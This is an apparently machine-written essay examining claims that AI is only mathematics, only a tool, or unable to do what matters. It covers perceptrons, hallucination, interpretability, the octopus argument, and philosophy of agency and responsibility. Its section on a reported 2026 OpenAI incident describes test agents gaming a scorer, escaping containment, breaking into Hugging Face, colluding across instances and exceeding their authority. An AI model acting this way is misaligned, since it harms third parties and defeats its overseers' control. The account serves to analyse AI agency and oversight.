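- For inputs 0 and 0 the output is 0, so 0 ≤ t.
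- For inputs 1 and 0 the output is 1, so w₁ > t.
- For inputs 0 and 1 the output is 1, so w₂ > t.
- For inputs 1 and 1 the output is 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Because t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights and threshold will work, however long anyone trains the unit.

Three threshold units can together compute XOR, although no single one can. Two of them, called a hidden layer, sit between the inputs and the final unit. The first, h₁, outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, which happens when at least one input is 1. The second, h₂, outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, which happens only when both are. The final unit outputs 1 if h₁ − h₂ > 0.5. When both inputs are 0, both hidden units output 0, so the final output is 0. When exactly one input is 1, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the final output is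 1. When both inputs are 1, both hidden units output 1, so their difference is 0 and the final output is 0.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved more general limits on single-layer machines in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They knew that machines with more layers could compute more, but their intuition was that extending the work to them would prove "sterile". The theorems are still correct, but the intuition proved wrong in the 1980s, when researchers popularised backpropagation, an efficient way to train networks with hidden layers. Someone who cited the theorems in 1990 as proof that neural networks could not compute XOR would have been wrong, because the theorems applied to single-layer machines and researchers were by then using networks with more layers.

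### Limits on present language models

The XOR proof has no equally simple counterpart for next-token prediction, because in principle a next-token predictor can reproduce any pattern of text. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, derive this from the chain rule of probability:

P(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × … × P(rₙ | r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

The left side is the probability of a whole text, and each factor on the right is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. A predictor that gets every factor right therefore produces whole texts with the right probabilities, including texts by people who planned their last sentence before writing the first. But this shows only that such a predictor could exist. It may need more computing power than anyone has, and training may fail to find it.

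A well-known objection is that small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each token, its chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept the arithmetic but point out that it describes a failure to carry out a plan, not a failure to learn one. A model may also be able to notice and correct a mistake.

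They found a more serious problem in training itself. They drew star-shaped maps in which several paths lead out from a centre and only one reaches a given goal. The model receives a list of the map's links and has to print the route from the centre to the goal. A person can solve this easily by working backwards from the goal. But in ordinary training the model sees the correct route so far before it predicts each next point. After the first step only one link leads onwards, so the model learns to look up that link. This shortcut is useless at the centre, where the model has to choose between paths. The trained models failed even on new maps of the kind they had practised on. In some settings, training the model to predict several future tokens at once solved the problem. Like the XOR proof, this result identifies a specific failure and its cause, and changing the method can remove the failure.

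The best-known limit of current models is that they state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) shows that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if every statement in the training data were true. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the title of a person's dissertation, which can't be inferred from their name. A model that has rarely or never seen the title has little basis for getting it right, but it has learned what such titles look like. When the researchers asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none gave the right title or year.

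Their analysis does not depend on next-word prediction or on the Transformer, the design behind most LLMs, so it does not support blaming the errors on predicting words. The guarantee of errors applies to a model that has learned to imitate the overall distribution of text, and it concerns how often such a model errs, not whether it will fail on any particular question. It does not show that every possible AI system must make things up. A program that answered only from a checked list of facts, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never state a falsehood, though it would be poor at conversation.

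The meaning of "hallucination is inevitable" also depends on the definitions. *Innovation* (2026) describes the framework of an earlier theorem by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if there is any chance that it will produce a statement absent from Wikipedia. Mistakes in Wikipedia would count as facts, and the model would be hallucinating if it said something true about your grandmother that Wikipedia doesn't mention. This is a reasonable simplification for a mathematician, but a hospital that wants to know how often a chatbot will get a dose wrong means something different by "hallucination".

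### From the training objective to the deployed system

Knowing how developers trained a model is not enough to know what it has learned to do. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who left the most descendants, but that doesn't mean a person playing chess is only reproducing. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask why critics call a model a "next-token predictor" rather than a "number cruncher". The natural answer is that developers optimised it to predict tokens. But developers then optimise it to answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning it is now more than a predictor. Grzankowski et al. compare this change to the history of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after its makers started to redesign it for children.

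Critics are right that it matters how a system produces its answers. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up replies that programmers had written in advance for everything anyone might say. Few philosophers would call it intelligent, however well it talked. LLMs do memorise some of their training text, and Millière and Buckner suggest assuming by default that an LLM works like Block's machine, and trying to refute that with evidence. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, have found several cases that looking up stored replies does not explain.

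In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves almost every time. The researchers found that they could read the position of the discs from the numbers inside the model. When they changed those numbers to flip a disc, the model began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. This showed that the model used its record of the board to make predictions. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a tiny network that had learned to add numbers on a "clock" that returns to 0 after 112. It first memorised the sums in its training data and later developed a general method that converts addition into rotation around a circle.

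Both of these models were small and had one narrow task. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers examined a commercial LLM, Claude 3.5 Haiku, while it wrote rhyming couplets. They expected it to choose its rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Instead, when the first line ended in "grab it", they found activity associated with "rabbit" before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted the concept "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". The model still produced one token at a time, but it had selected a target several tokens ahead. However, Anthropic was studying its own product, and its researchers said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

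In a larger study published in July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues looked for something like the "global workspace", a proposed feature of the brain that makes a small part of its activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning. They used a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages the effect of a model's internal activity on its later outputs across many contexts, and so picks out the concepts that the model is ready to put into words (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026).

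Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space. The model could use an item in it for different purposes. For example, once "France" was active, the model could name the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost its more demanding abilities. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that everything the model does is the same shallow prediction.

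Anthropic invited outside comment, including from Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), describes several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, during which the report changed partly in response to their questions. This scrutiny is useful, but it did not involve repeating the experiments. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

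People rarely use a bare model. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the model from the system that a company builds around it, which may include a search engine, a memory and other programs. In one experiment, giving GPT-4 search results improved its factual accuracy by 33 to 49 per cent, although the model was the same. In another, GeneGPT, a system that could query genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a set of questions about genes, while language models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Some of that gap may come from differences between the models. But a proof about what a model can compute on its own does not establish what it can do with a database.

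### The octopus and the parrot

Some critics do argue for the missing premise. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They define form as the marks or sounds themselves, and meaning as the relation between those marks or sounds and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to communicate.

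They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, but it has never seen anything on land. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one islander. It manages small talk. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, and cannot help.

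The thought experiment is stronger than the slogan about matrices because it identifies something missing from the training data. The octopus is already extremely intelligent, so a larger model would not obviously solve the problem. In a 2025 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender adds that children are a misleading comparison because they learn language from people who are doing things with them.

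The octopus example, however, has become a poor guide to how AI systems behave. Bender and Koller gave the islander's plea to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got useless replies, but today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. A defender can consistently say that this is because many people have written about bears, and that the islander, not the octopus, supplies the meaning. But the defender then gives up the prediction that a system without meaning will fail when someone needs help. Developers now also train leading models on images, people's ratings of answers and the results of running computer programs. Whether any of these connects words to the world in the right way is open to dispute, but Bender and Koller's conclusion was about systems that learn only from form.

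In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots" that string words together according to probabilities, with no reference to meaning. They wrote that the text is not based on any intention to communicate, model of the world or model of the reader's mind. Othello-GPT is some evidence against the claim about a model of the world, if that claim is meant to cover all models that learn from sequences. But a list of Othello moves determines the exact position on the board, while a list of English sentences leaves most facts about the world undetermined, so the result may not apply to language models.

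Lin points out that the phrase "stochastic parrot" began as shorthand for a much broader criticism. The 2021 paper discussed the environmental harm and financial cost of ever larger models, prejudice in their training data, and the danger that fluent text would mislead people. Saying "it's only a stochastic parrot" to mean that AI is nothing to worry about contradicts the paper's conclusion.

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, go further than Bender and Koller by rejecting the idea that language is a thing that data could capture. They regard it as an activity that living people do together. On their account, it requires a body, other participants and something at stake, because a conversation can go wrong and hurt the people in it. Their example is "algospeak", in which social media users invent substitutes for words that automatic moderators would remove. People do this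 because they risk losing their audience or their account, a risk that a language model does not face.

Birhane and McGann conclude that LLMs in their present form cannot be linguistic agents "the way humans are". A reader who accepts their theory of language should accept this careful conclusion. But cognitive scientists disagree about the theory, and the conclusion does not rule out systems that produce useful language in some other way.

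### Superfluity and exclusion

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) divides arguments of this kind into two types. Superfluity arguments claim that we can explain what a system does without mentioning a mind, while exclusion arguments claim that the system lacks something a mind requires. Either type may appeal to how developers trained the system or to how it works now. Two of the paper's four authors work at Google, which sells LLMs, but readers can check the reasoning themselves.

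"It isn't reasoning, it's predicting the next token" is a superfluity argument. It succeeds only if the explanation by token prediction competes with the explanation by reasoning, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and is the better of the two. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that the two usually compete. We explain a person's behaviour both by what they believe and by what their neurons do. Similarly, a model could correctly complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by reasoning or by reproducing a famous sentence it had memorised, and in both cases it would be predicting the next token.

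The critic's explanation is simpler, but Grzankowski and colleagues object that it is not very informative. It fits whatever the model writes, right or wrong, so we cannot use it to predict what the model will get right. Some mechanical explanations are much more useful, because we can use them to predict which tasks a model will get wrong and to look for fixes. A model may receive the word "strawberry" as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, which explains why LLMs have had trouble counting the r's in it. GPT-3 treated 940 as one token and 941 as two, which helps to explain its mistakes in long sums.

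Superfluity arguments are strongest when applied to consciousness. When a chatbot says it is in pain, its training on millions of human descriptions of pain is probably enough to explain the sentence, and Grzankowski and colleagues accept that in this case the explanation competes with the idea that the chatbot feels something. The argument is good here because we have no separate test for whether the chatbot is in pain, whereas we can test its arithmetic by giving it new sums.

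The claims that language models lack communicative intent and that understanding requires a body are both exclusion arguments. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that it is hard to show that a model does not represent its reader's state of mind, since a model that learns to please human judges might well come to represent what they want. They add that it is also hard to show that a mind requires a body, because cognitive scientists disagree about it. They accept that these replies leave the question open. They defend only the modest view that we may sometimes describe LLMs as having beliefs or knowledge in a thin sense, and they are much more cautious about experience.

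### Understanding and impact

Even if the critics are right that no LLM understands anything, we could not predict from that how LLMs will affect jobs, science or public safety. The lack of understanding would still matter a great deal to philosophers and to anyone tempted to treat a chatbot as a friend.

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by examining some 200 million positions a second, though hardly anyone thought it understood chess as he did. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a human professional would almost never have chosen. Lin notes that the move was highly effective and that professionals later adopted it, so AlphaGo changed how people play Go, regardless of what was going on inside the program.

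Birhane and McGann make a related comparison for a different purpose. They say we should no more take an LLM's output for human language than expect an Airbus to teach us how hummingbirds fly. They are right that an Airbus won't teach us this, but it does carry passengers across an ocean. Someone in 1900 who wanted to know whether flying machines would change the world would have learned little by asking whether they flapped their wings.

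A token can be part of a command to a bank's computer or an order to a laboratory. If a developer connects a model to such systems, as developers of agents do, the effects depend on which tokens the model produces and what the other machines do with them. Even some opponents of the slogan therefore concede too much. In their 2024 paper on next-token prediction, Grzankowski and colleagues write that if everyone were convinced that AI systems only predict tokens, it would be hard to see why they might threaten humanity's existence.

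Understanding could still affect impact indirectly. Chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear winner, which let a program practise against itself millions of times. Lin observes that AI systems which search for new solutions do best when a computer can check the results, and less well when people disagree about what counts as success. Such disagreement is much more common in running a school or negotiating a treaty. If people rely on understanding to cope with unfamiliar situations, a system without it may fail in those situations, and its effects on the world may be smaller than we would expect from its test scores. But this is a prediction about performance, which we can test by giving the system unfamiliar problems, without first agreeing on what understanding is.

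## The argument that AI is only a tool

People often call AI "only a tool" to reassure someone. A hammer does nothing until somebody picks it up, and if the same is true of a chatbot, we need to worry only about its users. Whereas "only mathematics" describes how AI works inside, "only a tool" describes how it relates to people. The phrase can mean any of three things:

- AI has no purposes of its own and pursues only the goals that people give it.
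- People remain responsible for what AI does.
- AI's effects will be no larger than those of ordinary tools.

Predictions that AI will transform the economy or endanger the public are about the size of its effects. Of the claims made by calling AI only a tool, only the claim that its effects will be ordinary contradicts these predictions. Yet speakers usually defend the claims about purposes and responsibility, which are easier to support, and then treat the one about effects as settled too.

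### The printing press and the atomic bomb

Printing had enormous effects, although the press had no purposes of its own and the authorities held people responsible for what it printed. In 1546, for example, a Paris court had the printer Étienne Dolet executed and his books burned. Johannes Gutenberg started printing in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 European presses had produced perhaps 20 million books. After 1517 printers spread Martin Luther's attacks on the Church across Germany in hundreds of thousands of copies, and western Christianity split. Gutenberg can hardly have intended this, since his early work included printing the Church's indulgences, whose sale Luther attacked.

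An atomic bomb has no purposes either, and people in a chain of command are responsible for its use. The bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima had killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of 1945. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki, three days after Hiroshima, but the weapons have shaped relations between the great powers ever since.

In both cases the statements about purposes and responsibility are true but the statement about ordinary effects is false, so it does not follow from them. A defender could instead argue from a base rate that most tools change little, so perhaps we should expect the same of AI until we learn otherwise. This argument is better, but corkscrews and steam engines are both tools, and calling AI a tool does not establish which of them it resembles. Even scholars who call AI a "normal technology" compare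 it with electricity.

### Whether tools are neutral

The claim that AI is only a tool often comes with the idea that tools are morally neutral. The same knife can chop onions or kill someone, so any good or evil must lie in how it is used. If this is right, society should concentrate on stopping bad users and leave the design of tools to engineers.

The political theorist Langdon Winner objected to this in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, arguing that a design can favour some people over others whatever its users intend. In his most famous example, the New York planner Robert Moses built about two hundred low bridges over the roads to the Long Island beaches. Winner wrote that Moses wanted to keep out buses, and with them the poor and Black New Yorkers who had no cars. Historians of technology repeated the story for years, but Joerges, in *Do Politics Have Artefacts*, says it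 "turns out to be counterfactual". Buses could reach the beaches by other roads.

Winner's better example was the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. The machine cut and shook the whole plant in one pass, and plant breeders produced tougher tomatoes to withstand it. It cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could afford it. By Winner's figures, California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, although the total crop grew, and mechanisation had eliminated some 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. Another cause was that in 1964 the United States ended a programme that had supplied farms with Mexican labourers, so growers had to find a substitute quickly. But the example doesn't depend on anyone's secret motives, because the harvester's price favoured large farms whatever the buyer intended.

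Winner's objection refutes the claim that tools are neutral, but it doesn't free anyone from responsibility. People designed the harvester and paid for the research, so they share responsibility with its users. The same reasoning applies to a program that ranks job applicants. Its developers choose what it measures and which past decisions it learns from, and those choices may lead a well-meaning employer to reject suitable people.

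The Catholic Church has moved towards a similar position while continuing to call AI a tool. In a 2024 speech, Pope Francis described AI as "above all else a tool", but contrasted it with a knife because an AI system can make choices independently of the person using it. His successor Leo XIV (2025) quoted that description in *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the Second Annual Conference*, and added that tools draw "much of their ethical force" from their users' intentions, which leaves room for other influences. Leo's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* (Vatican, 2026), a formal letter on Church teaching, still describes AI as a valuable tool but goes further by rejecting the idea that it is morally neutral, because every tool embodies choices about what to measure, ignore and optimise.

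Neither pope used the word "tool" to dismiss AI's impact. Leo's encyclical predicts that AI will tend to strengthen those who already have money, expertise and data, and that a few companies could influence elections and whole economies.

### From the hammer to the agent

In *AI is not an agent*, Anoush Margaryan (2025), a professor at Copenhagen Business School, responds to the historian Yuval Harari, who had said on television that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". She prefers to call AI a tool that serves goals chosen by people. She argues that calling it a competitor credits the machine with power that belongs to the people who design and control it, and that "collaborator" wrongly implies a partner of similar status who can share moral responsibility.

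Margaryan sets a high standard for agency. An agent must act with forethought and intention, regulate its own conduct, and reflect on its own thoughts and actions. She holds that machines cannot currently do these things. Her first two descriptions seem to let companies off too lightly. But she also says that AI "should remain firmly under human control", which is an aim that a person can share while doubting that today's systems are under such control.

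We can compare particular devices by asking who chooses the goal, who chooses the means and who checks the result, instead of asking whether AI as a whole is a tool or an agent. In the table, a device "chooses" something if the outcome depends on a calculation inside it that no person made or approved beforehand. This definition does not require the device to have a mind.

| Device | Who chooses the goal | Who chooses the means | Who checks the result |
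|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | The carpenter | The carpenter, blow by blow | The carpenter |
| Thermostat | The householder, by setting a temperature | The engineer, who built in one rule | The thermostat, by measuring the room |
| Autopilot | The pilots, by entering a route | The autopilot, within limits that engineers set | The autopilot's sensors and the pilots |
| Chatbot | The user, within the developer's rules | The model, token by token | The user, by reading the answer |
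| Agent | The user sets the task, and the agent sets smaller goals along the way | The agent, over many steps | Often the agent or another program, and sometimes a person |

A thermostat checks its own result, but it can only switch the heating on or off, so it can't surprise us much. An autopilot has more freedom, though engineers know in advance what kinds of adjustment it can make. A chatbot can produce almost any text, so it is far harder to predict how it will carry out a task. But a chatbot with no connection to other programs changes nothing outside the conversation until someone acts on its answer. That person is an important safeguard, which developers remove when they turn the same model into an agent that acts on its own output.

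By 2026 companies were selling systems across the whole range from chatbot to agent. If Matt Shumer's disputed account is accurate, the system that built his app belongs near the agent end of that range, because it tested its own code. GPT-6.1 Astra, the shelved OpenAI model that reportedly sometimes exceeded its authority, belongs there too. People still gave both systems their tasks. "Tool" is a reasonable word for a system that people start and can stop, but it doesn't describe how much the system decides in between.

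### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents provided the clearest evidence on whether AI is only a tool. The company was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have, but meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents, without being asked to, got around these controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as well as parts of OpenAI's own network.

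OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what had happened. Two came from METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

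Many of these agents had impossible tasks and began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. By the investigators' account, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Many already had the answers they needed to submit, but in their reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI says that its version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

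People gave the agents the goal of passing the test, but the agents chose the means, which included attacking a company that had nothing to do with the task. They also set themselves the smaller goal of learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the unusual activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. It is therefore no longer accurate to say that AI systems do only what people ask of them, and OpenAI itself writes of "dangerous actions that no human directed".

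A defender of the tool view might answer that machines have always done things nobody asked for. A lorry with failed brakes rolls downhill, and we don't say that it wanted to. In 1890 the psychologist William James suggested a useful test for whether something is pursuing an end, which is to see whether it changes its path when blocked. Iron filings move towards a magnet, but if we put a card in the way they just press against it. If someone builds a wall between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo climbs it or finds another way to reach her.

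By James's test, the agents behaved more like Romeo than like the lorry. OpenAI had closed some of the routes that agents used in earlier experiments and rebuilt the affected system by 8 July, but agents in the next round of tests found new routes. They also divided up the work and waited for one another's signals. They had purposes in the limited sense that they kept pursuing an end when the obvious way to it was blocked.

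This does not show that the agents disliked people, wanted to escape or had ambitions that would outlast the test. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that OpenAI had ruled out malicious intent, and that an engineer at Hugging Face thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. Fortune also suggested that the AI had not known it was hacking, but the investigation published four weeks later contradicts this. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had written in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined anyway, reasoning that they should help their "peers" and that the research into cheating was useful to all of them. OpenAI describes one agent that paused over whether it had permission, and another that then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

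Some of the agents' goals had also drifted a long way from their instructions. OpenAI found that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering access and information for the group. Others ran experiments for the group that were likely to make them fail their own tests. OpenAI traces much of this to training, which had rewarded some earlier cheating. The company also believes that teaching models to work together on shared tasks led them to cooperate where they should not have. Explaining the behaviour this way does not make the agents any more likely to follow their instructions.

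The evidence has limits. The investigators, who were not paid, spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week of activity. They agreed that the company could remove confidential material from their report, but say that the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions. They relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully record what caused the agents' actions. An internal research model carried out most of the attack, under reduced safeguards and on tasks that called for hacking, so we can't use the incident to estimate how often a customer's agent would do something similar.

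Margaryan could reply that none of this is forethought or reflection in her sense, however much the agents' text resembles it. She may be right, depending partly on whether AI systems understand anything. But if 700 programs can jointly attack a company without being agents by her definition, the company should not feel safer because AI fails to meet that definition.

### Responsibility for an agent

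*Instrumental Robots* (Köhler, 2020) defends the tool view differently, accepting that some AI systems are agents but arguing that people can still be responsible for using them as instruments. Köhler uses a much less demanding definition of an agent than Margaryan does. He counts a system as an agent if it has states that represent its surroundings, states that specify how those surroundings should be, and the ability to act when the two do not match. The Go program AlphaGo Zero qualifies because it represents the position on the board, aims at a winning position and makes moves to get there. Köhler calls such a system a minimal agent, meaning that it can act but, like an animal or a small child, cannot be morally responsible for what it does.

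Some philosophers worry that minimal agents create a "responsibility gap". If a self-driving car kills someone, we can't blame the car, and its makers and owner may say that they neither controlled nor foresaw what it did. Köhler answers that we have long used minimal agents as instruments and have rules for doing so. A trainer of police attack dogs must train them well and warn buyers of the risks, and the officer who handles the dog must keep it away from bystanders. Köhler thinks a 5 per cent chance of hurting an innocent person is morally the same whether it comes from a dog or from a machine with random behaviour.

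Köhler applies the same reasoning to systems that nobody can predict. A chess program makes moves its designers could not have foreseen, and this does no harm. But someone who sends out an armed robot with no idea what it will do is reckless, and is to blame for the result because they chose to use it. Even a reliable system carries some risk. If something goes wrong although the risk was low and the system's makers and users took proper care, he regards it as an accident for which nobody is to blame.

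By these standards, much of the responsibility for the July attack lies with OpenAI, and we can explain who should have prevented it without blaming the agents. The company chose the tests and relaxed the safeguards. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and nearly all the tasks the agents discussed during the attack came from that group. An internal team had noticed some of the forbidden behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

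However, Köhler's argument depends on his assumption that AI systems have what he calls supervised agency, which means that someone is watching who can stop them or take over. OpenAI could have stopped its agents, but for more than a week it did not know what they were doing. A developer in that position is still responsible for its agents, but can't intervene until it notices the problem.

### Large effects with people in charge

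Köhler's conclusion about who should answer for harm doesn't limit how much harm there will be, and his own account of accidents shows why. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an agent does something seriously harmful in one task out of 100,000, and that people around the world give copies of it 50 million tasks a day. There would be an average of 500 serious incidents a day, although each user took only a tiny risk and may have done nothing wrong. Attack dogs differ from one another, and a badly trained one can bite only the people near it, whereas copies of an AI model share their faults and can run in thousands of places at once.

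The damage in July was much smaller than this. OpenAI says the agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and did not affect OpenAI's customers. The attack is good evidence that agents can have unintended effects while people remain responsible for them, but we can't infer from it how large such effects will become.

Large effects also don't require an agent to misbehave. The tomato harvester did what its designers wanted, and thousands of growers still left the business. Margaryan, one of the clearest defenders of the tool view, warns that people may come to depend on AI tools and the logic built into them, and lose their privacy and their ability to decide for themselves. These effects would result from people using AI as intended.

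If people are responsible for what AI does, they have more reason to find out what it might do before they use it. The Vatican's encyclical draws this conclusion and calls for clear responsibility at every stage, from the people who design a system to those who rely on its decisions. It also calls for independent oversight, rigorous testing and sometimes slower adoption.

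## The argument that AI cannot do what matters

People who accept that AI can act without close supervision may still expect little from it, because they think it lacks the one ability that matters. They say a chatbot can write essays but has no common sense, so it will never do a lawyer's job or discover anything. They usually support this prediction with an example of something today's systems get wrong, but that failure is evidence about later systems only if they will share its cause.

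### Turing's list

The mathematician Alan Turing collected denials of this kind in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, when only a few electronic computers existed. He wrote that people would grant that a machine might do everything he had described, then insist that it would never do X. His examples included being kind, telling right from wrong, having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new.

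Turing remarked that people usually offered no support for the claim that a machine could never do some particular thing. He suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had met. Someone who has seen thousands of machines, each ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other, concludes that all machines must be like that. He compared this to English children who have only met people in England and decide that everybody speaks English, so it is silly to learn French. Experience with single-purpose machines is similarly poor evidence about a computer, which can follow any set of instructions.

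Machines now learn from experience and, by any ordinary standard, use words properly. People still argue over whether a machine has done something really new, though the AI solution to Erdős problem 728 is a fair candidate. Nobody has shown that a machine enjoys strawberries or falls in love, and we have no agreed way to find out. Denials about inner experience remain open, but those we can test by performance have done badly, and most claims about AI's impact depend on performance.

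Induction from past machines is sometimes reasonable. We can be confident that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine because physics explains why the attempts fail. A limit theorem gives the same kind of support. But most items on Turing's list never had such an explanation.

### The AI effect

Turing also predicted that when a machine did something critics had said it couldn't, they would think its method rather base once it was described, because it was bound to be mechanical. In *Machines Who Think* (1979), the AI historian Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever researchers got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. The habit of no longer counting a task as intelligent once a machine does it became known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up around 1970 as "Intelligence is whatever machines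 haven't done yet." People often quote him as saying "AI" instead of "intelligence", which he called a misquotation.

If we took Tesler's sentence as a definition, no machine could ever be intelligent, even if machines did every paid job. "AI isn't intelligent" would then be true, but it wouldn't help a worker decide whether to retrain.

In October 2026 the media scholar Nolan Higdon wrote in Random Lengths News that AI is "not intelligent at all" and likened it to autocomplete. He doubts that anyone will ever build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level ability across all kinds of tasks, partly because we cannot agree on what intelligence is. But disagreement about a word doesn't limit what a machine can do, just as biologists' disagreement about how to define a species doesn't prevent extinctions. Higdon also dismisses a recent mathematical result by reporting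 a belief that the AI's makers took it from human researchers, and he takes the escape of OpenAI's agents from their test as proof that they cannot follow basic instructions. He expects catastrophic harm from putting unintelligent systems in charge of important decisions, and wants laws against it. That warning depends on evidence that the systems make bad decisions, and it would be just as serious if we agreed to call them intelligent.

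### Dreyfus and the chess program

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the field was full of such promises. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he compared AI researchers to alchemists and pointed out that their programs, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old, could not yet play even amateur chess.

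Dreyfus had doubts because he thought that a good chess player "zeroes in" on the promising part of the board without considering most of the alternatives, whereas a program has to count them out. The counting soon becomes unmanageable. If each player has about 30 legal moves at every turn, looking three moves ahead for both sides means examining 30⁶, or about 730 million, sequences.

In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game of chess to Mac Hack, a program Richard Greenblatt had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and AI researchers were delighted. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of 1965 and had never called a better one impossible. This is a fair defence of his sentence about amateur chess. But the paper argued that AI had made easy early gains and was now stuck, and readers reasonably took the state of computer chess as evidence for that.

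Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty for one to beat the champion. Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by searching through possible moves, skipping lines that could not affect its choice. Dreyfus may well have been right about how people play chess, but a machine didn't have to play like a person to win. His doubts about giving computers common sense held up better. The researchers he criticised hoped to write down everyday knowledge as explicit rules, and after decades of trying, most of the field turned to systems that learn from examples.

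### Marcus and the wall

Gary Marcus made the best-known recent claim of this kind in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay for the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. Deep learning, the method behind LLMs, trains neural networks with many layers. Marcus wrote that it works well when rough answers will do, such as finding a photograph of a rabbit on a phone, but is unreliable when mistakes are costly. He also disputed the hope that larger models would fix this. Researchers had found "scaling laws", regular patterns in which a model's prediction errors fall as developers add data and computing power. Marcus objected that these patterns are observations that may stop holding, and that they measure prediction rather than comprehension. He recommended combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules.

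Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had been collecting questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. In one, somebody puts two trophies on a table and adds another, and the model has to give the total. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thought that larger models would get such questions right. Marcus offered him a bet that within a day of getting access to GPT-4, the next model, he and Davis would find many failures in reasoning about objects, time and causes. Alexander explained in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that he refused the bet because he too expected Marcus and Davis to find such failures. He claimed only that the next model would fix particular errors in the existing one.

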